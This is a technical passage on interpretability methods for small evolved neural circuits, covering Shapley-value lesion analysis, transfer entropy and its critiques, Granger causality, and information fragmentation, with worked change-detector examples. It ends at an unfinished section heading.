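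Let v(S) be the fitness of the network when only the components in the set S are intact, minus its fitness with all components removed. If the network has n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to S. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The value is therefore the average gain from adding i when the analyst rebuilds the network in random order.

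The variant change detector has three gates and six orderings. With no gates, accuracy is 50%. It rises to 100% as soon as the copy gate and at least one comparison gate are in place, and the gate that completes this combination receives all 50 points:

| Order in which gates are added | Copy gate | Comparison gate 1 | Comparison gate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 1, 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Copy, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
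| 1, copy, 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, copy, 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, copy | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, copy | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **33.3** | **8.3** | **8.3** |

The copy gate receives two thirds of the gain and each comparison gate one sixth. Single knockouts gave losses of 50, 0 and 0.

The Shapley value is the only way of assigning values to components that has four properties. The values always add up to the total gain. Interchangeable components receive equal values, and a component that never makes a difference receives zero. If fitness is a sum of scores on several tasks, a component's value is the sum of its values on those tasks.

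A component's Shapley value does not show how it works with other components. In the original change detector, which needs both of its gates, each gate has a value of 25 points. Each would also have a value of 25 in a circuit where either of two gates could produce the full 50-point gain. The interaction between the gates differs, at +50 points when both are needed and −50 when either is enough. MSA therefore measures interactions as well as individual contributions.

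### The number of lesions

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the fitness of every subset of the n components, or 2ⁿ measurements. The variant change detector needs 8 measurements, ten neurons need 1,024, and 100 components need about 10³⁰.

For larger networks, the analyst can sample orderings. They start with everything removed, restore the components one by one in a random order and record each gain, then average the gains over many such orders. In the variant, restoring a comparison gate adds 50 points in one order out of six and nothing in the rest, so its true value is 8.3. After 100 random orders, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.9 points. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many orders. The analyst can also measure a sample of lesions, train a model to predict the others and calculate the values from the predictions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller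 analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presents versions of MSA designed for large networks and applies them to evolved foragers with up to 100 components.

In the same year, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used both exact and estimated values in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*. Their foragers had to wait on a food item for exactly K steps before eating it, with K between 1 and 6. Each network had ten neurons, so they could test all 1,024 combinations of lesioned neurons, but they had to sample combinations of the 100 connections between neurons. They replaced a lesioned neuron's activity with random firing at its usual average rate.

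They also measured how evenly the contributions were spread over the neurons:

D = 1 − σ(c) / √((N − 1)/N²),

where σ(c) is the standard deviation of the contributions as fractions of the total, and N is the number of neurons. D is 0 if one neuron does everything and 1 if all contribute equally. On average, D was higher for longer waiting periods, so counting further seemed to involve more of the network. Some of these averages came from only four to six successful agents.

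D is also sensitive to redundant components. The original change detector has two equal contributions and a D of 1. Adding the second comparison gate lowers D to 0.5, although the circuit performs the same computation. A difference in D between two networks can therefore come from redundancy rather than from how they solve the task.

### Contributions to individual outputs

Researchers have since applied Shapley values to much larger trained networks. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) ranked the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by Shapley value. A filter is a unit that responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image. Removing the 30 highest-ranked filters practically destroyed the network's accuracy.

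In later work on MSA, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2021) used an artificial network to study the problems of inferring function from brain lesions, where many interacting elements may contribute to the same function. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended MSA to networks with thousands of outputs, such as the pixels of an image. Their version gives each unit a map of its contributions to the separate outputs instead of a single number.

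The same idea makes the change detector easier to understand. Instead of one value for overall accuracy, each gate can have a separate value for each combination of previous and current input. In the variant, these are the average gains in the probability of a correct answer:

| Previous input → current input | Copy gate | Each comparison gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
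| 1 → 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 → 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The copy gate contributes only when the previous input was 1, which is when the circuit needs its memory. The comparison gates have negative values in the last row because, without the copy gate, they signal a change that did not happen. Averaged over the four rows, the values are 1/3 for the copy gate and 1/12 for each comparison gate, or 33.3 and 8.3 percentage points, as before.

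### A test against a known structure

In an evolved network, nobody knows in advance which components are redundant, so there is no independent check on the analysis. Tomaszewski built artificial networks with known structure to provide one (*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, 2026). Each had 24 components, including three critical ones, three redundant pairs and three complementary pairs, which contributed only while both members worked. A learning program had to infer these roles from the effects of lesions. It could test all 24 components individually but only 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and it could try eight substitutions of one component for another.

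Single lesions were enough to identify the critical components perfectly in all 20 networks, but they were almost useless for finding redundant pairs. When Tomaszewski ranked pairs by how likely they were to be redundant, adding up the losses from single lesions gave an average precision of 0.01, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The program that also used pair lesions reached 0.54 and correctly predicted a positive interaction for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs.

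The program failed on the complementary pairs, with an average precision of 0.016, and predicted a negative interaction for only 18% of them. It had trouble inferring the results of tests it had not carried out. Joint lesions themselves were not at fault, because the networks were built so that testing a complementary pair directly would give a negative interaction. In a network this small, an analyst could avoid the problem by measuring all 276 pairs.

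Overall, simple addition was still the best method for predicting the joint losses of untested pairs. Its mean error was 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the program, because most pairs hardly interacted. On a selection of pairs that did interact, addition's error was 0.054 and the program's was 0.028. Predictions can therefore be very accurate on average and still miss the redundant pairs.

### Compensation after ablation

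The spare comparison gate behaves the same whether or not its twin is present. But in trained language models, the rest of the network can react to a removal. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a part of the model that moves information between words, and found that a later layer changed its output and made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and could therefore encourage backups.

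*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation in several families of models after removing single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied considerably between inputs. Part of it came from a step near the end of the model that rescales the signal, so compensation does not always come from a dedicated backup.

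Tomaszewski cites a 2026 analysis by Vaidyanathan and colleagues of activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. They showed that the resulting scores include interactions between components, and that ranking components one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on others.

A small loss after a knockout has at least three possible explanations. The component may do nothing useful, another may already be doing the same job, or another may have changed its behaviour in response. To check for the last, the analyst can record the suspected backup's activity before and after the knockout. They can also repeat the knockout while holding the later components at the values they had in the intact network. If the loss is then much larger, the later components were compensating.

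### Averaging over broken networks

One objection to Shapley values is that they mostly describe broken networks. The formula gives equal weight to every size of the set S. In a network of 100 components, removing a component from the otherwise intact network therefore gets only 1% of the weight, while about half goes to networks that have lost more than half of their components. Such networks may behave in ways that the intact one never does. The comparison gates' value of −1/3, for example, comes entirely from circuits without a copy gate.

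Redundancy becomes visible only in damaged networks. Removing one comparison gate has no effect while the other is present, so tests on nearly intact networks would give both a contribution of zero. This justifies removing enough components to reveal redundancy, but not giving equal weight to networks of every size. The accurate predictions of functional contribution analysis do not settle whether equal weighting is justified, because they also concern damaged networks.

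Analysts can study small evolved circuits more directly by measuring every combination of gates. With eight gates, 92 tests cover every removal of one, two or three gates, and 256 measurements cover every possible subset. The analyst can then list the smallest sets of gates that still achieve full fitness. The variant change detector has two such sets, each containing the copy gate and one of the two comparison gates. The list shows that the copy gate is necessary and that one comparison gate is spare, without averaging over broken circuits.

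## Transfer entropy between pairs of neurons

Knockouts show which gates a network needs, but not which signals pass between its neurons while it works. To find those signals, an analyst can record the intact network and check whether one neuron's activity helps to predict another's. Mutual information is symmetric, so a simple way to add direction is to measure it between neuron X at time t and neuron Y at time t+1.

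This time-delayed mutual information can be high even when neither neuron affects the other. Suppose two unconnected neurons, X and Y, alternate between 0 and 1 in step with each other. The state of each gives one full bit of information about the other's next state. But Y's own past already predicts its next state, so X adds no information.

### The definition

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure that leaves out whatever the target's own past already provides. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

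TE(X→Y) = H(Y′ | Y⁻) − H(Y′ | Y⁻, X⁻),

where Y′ is the state of Y at time t+1, Y⁻ is the last k states of Y up to time t, and X⁻ is the last l states of X up to time t. The first term is the uncertainty about Y's next state for an observer who knows Y's past. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows X's past. Transfer entropy is therefore a conditional mutual information, I(Y′; X⁻ | Y⁻). Written with probabilities, it is

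TE(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y⁻, x⁻) log₂ [ p(y′ | y⁻, x⁻) / p(y′ | y⁻) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of next state and pasts. Between two binary neurons it lies between 0 and 1 bit, and it usually differs between the two directions. For the two alternating neurons it is 0 both ways.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated chain of chaotic units, each of which influenced only the next one. The transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero at every coupling strength he tried. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was zero, as it should be for units that are merely synchronised.

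### One gate with random inputs

The simplest test of the measure on a Markov Brain is a single gate. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips at every step, and let one gate read both and write to Z. Z's own past is then irrelevant, and the transfer entropy from X to Z is just the mutual information between X and the next Z. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated the values for all 16 two-input gates, which fall into four groups:

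| Gates | Entropy of Z | From X | From Y | Entropy minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY and NOT (four gates, shown here for input X) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND, OR, NAND, NOR, AND-NOT, OR-NOT (eight gates) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR, EQU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant output (two gates) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is exactly right for a copy gate. An AND gate gives 0.31 bits from each input, as in the earlier AND example, and the two values add up to 0.19 bits less than the output's entropy. The second input gives 0.19 bits more when the first is known than it does alone, and a measure that takes one source at a time misses this.

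With an XOR gate, pairwise transfer entropy captures none of the information that the inputs give about the output. If X is 1, Z is the opposite of Y, and if X is 0, Z equals Y. Since Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is Z in both cases. Each input alone therefore gives no information about the output, although the two together determine it. Cryptographers use this property in the one-time pad, where a message combined with a random key by XOR is unreadable without the key. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami therefore call XOR and EQU encrypting gates, and say that the AND-like gates "obfuscate".

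They label the last column "TE error", but they also call it naive to expect the separate values to add up to the output's entropy. Each value correctly measures how well one source predicts Z. An analyst makes an error by adding the values up as if they accounted for everything that reached Z, or by taking a zero to mean that there is no connection.

### Feedback and the question of attribution

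The results change if Z also reads itself. Let

Z(t+1) = Y(t) XOR Z(t),

with Y again a fair coin. Y alone still gives no information about the next Z. But transfer entropy is conditional on Z's past, and for an observer who already knows Z(t), the value of Y(t) settles the matter. The transfer entropy from Y to Z is therefore 1 bit. The information that Z's past alone gives about its next state is 0, so the whole bit appears to come from Y, although the gate treats its two inputs alike.

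This example comes from *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015), the best-known critique of the measure. The paper defines information flow from X to Y as information now in Y that was caused solely by X's past. In the feedback loop, no part of the bit meets this definition. An analyst who starts with Y's record and then adds Z's past would attribute the whole bit to Z instead, with equal justification, because the bit belongs to the pair. Transfer entropy therefore overestimates the flow in the loop. In the case without feedback, it is zero even though an influence plainly exists.

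James and colleagues trace both failures to a common misreading of conditional information. Schreiber had written that conditioning excludes the effects of shared history. It removes what the two pasts have in common, but it also adds any information available only from both pasts together. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, but object to reading it as a quantity that travels from one place to another. They also object to network diagrams with one arrow for each large transfer entropy. For an XOR gate without feedback, such a diagram would show three unconnected nodes.

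Tehrani-Saleh and Adami reply that the problem comes from Shannon's mutual information, which relates two variables at a time, rather than from Schreiber's formula. This is a fair point about its source, but the problem still affects the diagrams.

The feedback result is easier to interpret if transfer entropy is divided, as in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011), into a part that depends on the target's present state and a part that does not. In the paper's example, a neuron X copies a random neuron Y whenever X is 0. When X is 1, it takes the opposite of Y with probability d and copies Y otherwise. This is a copy gate at d = 0 and the XOR loop at d = 1. The transfer entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but it is entirely state-independent in the copy gate and entirely state-dependent in the XOR loop. Someone who wants to control X by setting Y therefore needs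 to know X's present state in the XOR loop, but not in the copy gate.

Williams and Beer also reanalysed one of Schreiber's examples, the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnea. Schreiber had found more transfer from heart to breath than from breath to heart, but cautioned that both signals might be responding to a common trigger. Williams and Beer found that the state-independent part of the transfer was consistent with zero in both directions. Heart rate helped to predict breathing mainly when the chest was emptiest and, to a lesser extent, when it was fullest.

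The feedback values for the other gates need some care. For an AND gate, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami give 0.5 bits from Y and 0.31 bits from Z's own past. This assumes that Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at time t. The XOR loop keeps it that way, but in an AND loop Z stays at 0 once it reaches 0. In a long recording of the AND loop, Z has no entropy left, so the transfer entropy into it is practically zero.

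A cheap check is to compute the time-delayed mutual information as well and compare the two:

| Relation between X and Y | Time-delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X, and X is random | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y alternate in step | 1 | 0 |
| Y(t+1) = X(t) XOR Y(t), and X is random | 0 | 1 |

James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, call these intrinsic, shared and synergistic flow. Real pairs of neurons may mix all three, and two measurements cannot separate three unknowns. To estimate them, they blur the record of Y's past in every possible way and take the lowest conditional mutual information that results. This is an upper bound on the intrinsic flow, and subtraction then gives estimates of the other two.

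### The change detector and its input

The change detector contains a copy gate, which is the best case for transfer entropy, and an XOR gate, which is the worst. With a fair random input and histories of one step, the transfer entropy from S to M is 1 bit, because S completely determines M's next state and M's present state is the previous input, which is independent of the current one.

The transfer entropy from S to D is 0. The next value of D is S(t) XOR M(t), so S(t) does not help predict it without M(t). Knowing D(t) does not help either, because D(t) shows only whether the two previous inputs differed, so M(t) is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The transfer entropy from M to D is 0 for the same reason. A diagram based on these numbers would have one arrow, from the sensor to the memory, and would leave the output neuron unconnected.

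These zeros depend on the input as well as the wiring. Suppose that S is on only a quarter of the time, still at random. D then fires with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, which gives it an entropy of 0.95 bits. For an observer who knows S, the remaining uncertainty is that of M, which is on a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. S and the next D now share

0.95 − 0.81 = 0.14 bits

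of mutual information, although no gate or connection has changed. M is usually 0, so the next D is usually equal to S, and an observer can exploit this.

The transfer entropies change too:

| Pair | S on half the time | S on a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| S→M | 1 | 0.81 |
| S→D | 0 | 0.26 |
| M→D | 0 | 0.11 |

S and M play the same role in the XOR gate, yet S now has more than twice the transfer entropy of M, because D's past carries information about M. If D(t) is 0, the two previous inputs were the same, and nine times out of ten both were 0. Knowing D(t) therefore already gives a good idea of M, which makes S more useful for predicting the next D and leaves less for M to add. Ranking the gate's inputs by transfer entropy would thus partly reflect the statistics of the stimulus.

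Transfer entropy also depends on the history lengths. If the analyst uses the last two states of S instead of one, the transfer entropy from S to D is 1 bit even with a fair input, because M holds S(t−1). But this bit combines the direct connection from S to D with the route through M, so the analyst cannot tell from it which of them exists.

### Estimation from a recording

The values so far come from known probabilities. For an evolved network, the analyst has to estimate them:

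1. Record the state of every neuron at every time step, over all the trials.
2. Choose the history lengths k and l. The next state of a Markov Brain depends only on its present state, so k = l = 1 is the natural choice.
3. For each ordered pair of neurons, go through the recorded transitions and count how often each combination of Y′, Y⁻ and X⁻ occurs. Binary neurons have 2^(k+l+1) combinations, or eight when both histories are one step long.
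4. Turn the counts into frequencies and put them into the formula.
5. Choose a threshold, and treat values above it as evidence of a link.

The six-step run of the change detector from the first section contains five transitions. To estimate the transfer entropy from M to D, sort them by the present state of D. D was 0 before three of them, and its next state was 0 once and 1 twice, an uncertainty of 0.92 bits. It was 1 before the other two, followed by 0 once and 1 once, which is 1 bit. The average is 0.95 bits. Sorting by M as well leaves only one ambiguous case, which covers two of the five transitions, so the uncertainty falls to 0.4 bits. The estimate is 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 bits. The estimate for S→M comes close to its long-run value, but the other five pairs should be at 0 and all come out positive:

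| Pair | Gate connects them? | Long recording | Six-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→M | yes | 1 | 0.95 |
| S→D | yes | 0 | 0.15 |
| M→D | yes | 0 | 0.55 |
| M→S | no | 0 | 0.55 |
| D→S | no | 0 | 0.15 |
| D→M | no | 0 | 0.55 |

An estimate made in this way cannot be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance regularities in a short record can only raise the estimate. Here they produce an apparent flow from the output back to the sensor, even though the sensor's values come from a random source outside the network.

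A threshold is meant to screen out such accidents. One way to choose it is to shuffle the source's values among the transitions many times, recomputing the transfer entropy each time to see how large it gets by chance. The five values of S in the example can be arranged in ten ways, and two of these give an estimate of 0.95 bits into M, so even the copy gate's link would fail an ordinary significance test on this run. The test becomes useful with more data, but it tests only whether a statistical relation exists, not how it arises.

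With continuous signals, the analyst must also divide the values into bins or estimate their probabilities from nearby data points, and the result can depend on how this is done. Binary neurons avoid this problem because their values are already discrete.

### Granger causality

Economists had a similar idea decades earlier. In the method that Clive Granger introduced in 1969, X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. The usual version makes both predictions by linear regression and compares their errors:

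F(X→Y) = ln [ var(e) / var(e′) ],

where e is the error without X's past and e′ the error with it.

*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves that F is twice the transfer entropy, measured with natural logarithms, if all the signals jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. In bits, the transfer entropy is then half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two variances, so a source that halves the variance of the error transfers half a bit. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) finds that correlation suppresses Granger causality, and uses this equivalence to extend the result to Gaussian transfer entropy.

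Markov Brains are far from Gaussian, so the two measures can give completely different results. In the XOR feedback loop, neither Y nor Z is correlated with the next Z, so a linear regression on them has no predictive power and F is 0, while the transfer entropy is 1 bit. A nonzero Granger causality, however, always implies a nonzero transfer entropy. Granger causality has the practical advantage that statisticians know how its estimates are distributed in large samples when there is no real effect. Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy in 2009 and expected significance tests to be hard.

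### Prediction and causal effect

Despite its name, Granger causality measures prediction, as transfer entropy does, and one neuron can predict another without affecting it. Suppose a second neuron, P, copies S as M does, and another neuron, Q, copies P. M and P then always hold the same value, so M predicts Q's next value perfectly. The transfer entropy from M to Q is 1 bit, even though no gate connects them and changing M would not change Q.

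Branching networks often contain common sources of this kind. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) calculated transfer entropy for several kinds of Gaussian network. Transfer entropy identified the true connections in directed loops, but in directed trees, unless the calculation also accounted for other nodes, it implied many connections that did not exist.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that prediction and causation need separate measures. For causal effect they use "information flow", which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani had proposed. The experimenter sets the source to different values while holding the target's other inputs fixed, and measures how much information the imposed value gives about the result. In the change detector with a fair input, information flow is 1 bit from S to D and 1 bit from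 M to D, whereas transfer entropy is 0 for both.

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that each update according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. Under rule 54, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. With a target history of 16 steps, the average transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, while the causal measure gave 0.523 bits. In the background, each cell's own past was enough to predict it, so a neighbour's state added almost no information, even though changing the neighbour would still have changed the cell. Transfer entropy was high mainly along the gliders' paths.

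The causal measure shows how the cells depend on one another, and transfer entropy identifies the moving patterns. Lizier and Prokopenko also found apparent transfer between cells two places apart in a single step, although the update rule allows no influence over that distance in one step. This happened because the distant cell was correlated with the true source. They conclude that an analyst should first establish which sources have a causal effect and apply transfer entropy only to those.

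When intervention is impossible, they suggest conditioning on all the other causal inputs and using the shortest history that covers the target's own influence on itself. In the automaton this gave 0.521 bits, almost the same as the causal measure. But this method can fail if important combinations of values never occur in the recording. The constant neuron K from the section on single knockouts is an example. Setting K to 0 halves the detector's accuracy, but K is never 0 in the intact circuit, so no calculation on recordings of that circuit can reveal the dependence.

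### A test on evolved circuits

Whether these problems matter in practice depends on how often evolution produces the gates and correlations that cause them. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami examined this in the 98 motion detectors and 71 sound localizers that had reached perfect fitness.

They first made an estimate from the gates alone. For each essential gate, they looked up the values for random inputs and added up the misattributed bits over the network:

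| Per network | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly attributed | 3.31 bits | 3.95 bits |
| Misattributed | 1.33 bits | 2.39 bits |
| Misattributed, per essential gate | 0.25 bits | 0.34 bits |

An AND-like gate contributes only 0.19 bits of error, so the averages per gate show that encrypting gates were present in both sets of networks and had a larger effect in sound localization. The estimate is crude, as Tehrani-Saleh and Adami say. The inputs of a gate inside a working network are not independent or evenly balanced, and the change detector shows how much this can alter the result.

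The second test used recordings of each network during its trials. Each motion detector had 16 trials, and each trial gave four snapshots of the network, including the silent starting state, for a total of 64. Each sound localizer had five trials and therefore 20 snapshots. The researchers computed the transfer entropy for every ordered pair of neurons, with histories of one step, and counted any value above zero as a detected link.

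To check the detections, they built a map of which neurons really affect which others in each network. They first listed the input and output neurons of every gate, leaving out gates with a constant output. They then used the complete table of the network's 65,536 states to write each neuron's next state as a Boolean function of all the neurons, and removed any input that made no difference.

The second step is necessary because several gates can write to the same neuron. Suppose one gate computes X AND Y, another computes X AND NOT Y, and both write to Z. Under the OR rule, Z becomes X, so Y has no influence on Z even though both gates read it.

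The results, averaged over the networks, were:

| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (real links detected) | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Hit rate | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| False alarms (links detected that do not exist) | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| False-alarm rate | 7.7% | 18.5% |

Transfer entropy found roughly three quarters of the real links. But only about a quarter of the links it indicated in the motion detectors were real, and fewer than a fifth of those in the sound localizers.

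Low false-alarm rates can produce these large numbers because most pairs of neurons have no link. A network of 16 neurons has 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's effect on itself. The published figures imply that a motion detector has about 9 real links and 247 pairs without one. Missing a quarter of the 9 leaves about 7 hits, while 7.7% of the 247 is 19 false alarms. An analyst who knew only the miss and false-alarm rates could easily think the method reliable. The share of detected links that are real is more useful for drawing a wiring diagram, and it falls as networks become larger and more sparsely connected.

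The counts also depend on how strictly the influence map defines a link. In a 2019 preprint of the same study, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami reported 13.1 hits and 15.2 false alarms for motion detection, and 21.5 and 34.4 for sound localization. The hit rates, 69.8% and 80.9%, were similar to those in the published version. But the preprint's figures imply about 19 real links per motion detector, twice as many as in the published version, so the influence map had changed considerably between the two.

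Even the published map is only an approximate standard, as its makers acknowledge. It covers all the states a network could be in, but a network performing its task visits only some of them. An input like K, which is necessary but never changes, would count as a real link that transfer entropy missed, even though no information passes along it.

### Thresholds and longer histories

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the misses to encrypting and obfuscating gates. Some of the false alarms ran against the only direction in which a signal could travel. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that periodic signals can produce such accidental correlations, which are likely in short recordings. Each recording of the sound localizers had four snapshots, and therefore three transitions, so there were only 15 transitions for estimating the frequencies of eight combinations.

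Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but also removes hits. In the six-step run of the change detector, a threshold of zero gives three hits and three false alarms, and a threshold of 0.2 bits leaves two of each. The false alarms all disappear only above 0.55 bits, where the copy gate's link is the only link left. Lowering the threshold cannot recover the misses in the evolved circuits, because it was already zero.

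A longer target history has a similar effect. With k = 2, the six-step run has four usable transitions. Each two-step history of M now occurs only once, so M's own past appears to predict its next state perfectly and no other neuron can improve the prediction. The false link from D to M and the real link from S to M both disappear. Across all six pairs, the longer history removes all three false alarms and two of the three hits, leaving only the link from M to D.

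In a long recording of a noisy system, the analyst can avoid this by collecting more data, so that each history occurs many times. More data would not help with the evolved circuits, because one task has only 16 possible trials and the other has 5, and the networks are deterministic, so every repetition is identical. Each additional step of history also uses up a transition. With two-step histories for both neurons, a sound localizer has 10 usable transitions for 32 combinations. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami conclude that for such small systems, longer histories reduce false alarms but increase misses.

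Because a Markov Brain's wiring is known, an analyst can remove the false alarms more directly. They can draw the influence map first, as Lizier and Prokopenko's advice implies, and compute transfer entropy only for pairs that the map connects. The values then describe how much each connection contributes to prediction during the task. The zeros at XOR gates remain, and removing them requires a measure that considers several sources at once.

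## Information carried by groups of neurons

Pairwise transfer entropy fails to detect the inputs of an XOR gate because it is computed for one source at a time. Treating several neurons as a single variable solves this problem. A group of n binary neurons has up to 2ⁿ joint states, and the formulas for entropy and mutual information apply to these states unchanged.

In the change detector with a fair random input, S and M together show whether the input has just changed, although neither does so alone:

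I(S; change) = 0, I(M; change) = 0, I(S,M; change) = 1 bit.

This is synergy, information that the neurons carry together but neither carries alone. The opposite is redundancy. If a second memory neuron, P, copies S as M does, M and P each carry 1 bit about the previous input, but together they still carry only 1 bit.

The simplest way to tell the two cases apart is to subtract the separate amounts from the joint one:

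I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

The difference is +1 bit for S and M, −1 bit for the two copies, and +0.19 bits for the inputs of an AND gate. It depends on the stimulus as well as the wiring. In the earlier case where S is on only a quarter of the time, the difference falls to 0.95 − 0.14 − 0.14 = 0.67 bits. It measures only the balance between synergy and redundancy, so a pair with 1 bit of each scores zero, the same as a pair with neither.

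### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition tries to measure the parts separately. For two sources it divides the information about Y into a redundant part (Red), which either source gives, two unique parts (Uni₁ and Uni₂), which only one source gives, and a synergistic part (Syn). The parts have to satisfy three equations:

- I(X₁;Y) = Red + Uni₁
- I(X₂;Y) = Red + Uni₂
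- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Uni₁ + Uni₂ + Syn

If no part can be negative, these equations determine all four parts for the change detector, where Syn is 1 bit and the rest are zero, and for the two copies, where Red is 1 bit and the rest are zero. Most cases need a further definition, because there are four unknowns and three equations. For the AND gate, Red could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, and Syn is always 0.19 bits more than Red.

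In 2010, Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each value of Y, averaged over those values. By this definition, the AND gate has 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

If Y is the pair (X₁,X₂) and the two sources are independent fair bits, the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, because each source provides 1 bit about every value of Y. This is strange because the sources have nothing in common, and it would be more natural to say that each provides 1 unique bit. Researchers have since proposed other definitions, which disagree in some cases, and none has become standard.

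In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) object to the 2010 rule's use of the information about a single value. This quantity is not additive, which they regard as a serious flaw. They prefer to keep ordinary Shannon quantities and accept negative values. For the XOR gate, the information shared by all three variables is −1 bit, which they interpret as a sign of encryption.

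The decomposition also becomes unmanageable as the number of sources grows. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and eight give more than 10²². Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, left out the decomposition for this reason, and added that it was unlikely to reveal fundamental differences that transfer entropy had not already shown.

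### Information fragmentation

To find where a network holds a piece of information, an analyst doesn't need to divide it into parts. It is enough to know which groups of neurons hold it. Bohm and colleagues developed information fragmentation analysis for this purpose:

1. Choose the features to look for, such as the correct answer or the size of an object.
2. Record the joint state of all neurons, together with the features.
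3. For every set of neurons, calculate its mutual information with each feature, and divide by the feature's entropy. The results form a matrix with one row per feature and one column per set.
4. For each feature, find the smallest set whose value reaches a chosen threshold θ, where θ = 1 means perfect prediction. The size of this set is the feature's fragmentation.

The change detector has seven sets of neurons. In a long recording with a fair random input, its matrix is:

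| Feature at time t | S | M | D | S,M | S,D | M,D | S,M,D | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Previous input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input has just changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Input two steps ago | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, M and D together determine the input from two steps ago, although no single neuron stores it. M holds the previous input, and D indicates whether that input differed from the one before it.

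A feature can have more than one minimal set. Bohm and colleagues call a set distinct if it reaches the threshold and contains no smaller set that does. When a feature has several distinct sets, the recording cannot show which of them the network relies on.

### Following the information through a memory task

Bohm and colleagues first applied the method to n-back, a memory task. A network with eight memory neurons receives one random bit per time step and has to report, on five outputs, the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. After 40,000 generations, 100 of 250 runs had produced a Markov Brain that performed the task perfectly. Bohm and colleagues show the matrices of four of these brains, from simplest to most complex.

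In two of the brains, a single memory neuron held the answer for each output. In the third, the fifth output depended on two neurons, m2 and m7, neither of which gave any information alone. In the fourth, one answer was spread over three neurons.

These matrices show where the answers are just before the output, but not how they got there. To trace the route, the analyst builds a second matrix. Its features are the outputs and memory neurons at one time step, and its sets come from the input and memory neurons at the step before. An arrow then runs to each neuron from every member of the sets that predict it perfectly. (For n-back this makes 13 features and 511 sets. The paper gives 9 features and 8,192 sets, which seems to swap the two groups of neurons.)

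For the change detector, the method identifies {S} as the set that predicts the next M and {S,M} as the set that predicts the next D. The diagram has arrows from S to M, S to D and M to D. These are all the real connections, including the two that pairwise transfer entropy missed.

In the third brain, the arrows revealed an odd way of delaying a signal. Let a and b be two successive bits that arrive in neuron m6:

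| Time | m6 | m2 | m7 | Fifth output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | a | | | |
| t+1 | b | a | | |
| t+2 | | b | a XOR b | |
| t+3 | | | | a |

The network encrypts a by XORing it with b, then decrypts it by XORing the result with the same b, which cancels the first operation. This delays a by three steps, as would a chain of copy gates through two neurons. Bohm and colleagues report that such cycles were not rare. One of the brains with unfragmented answers also contained an encryption cycle among its memory neurons, which only the flow diagram revealed.

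### Block Catch

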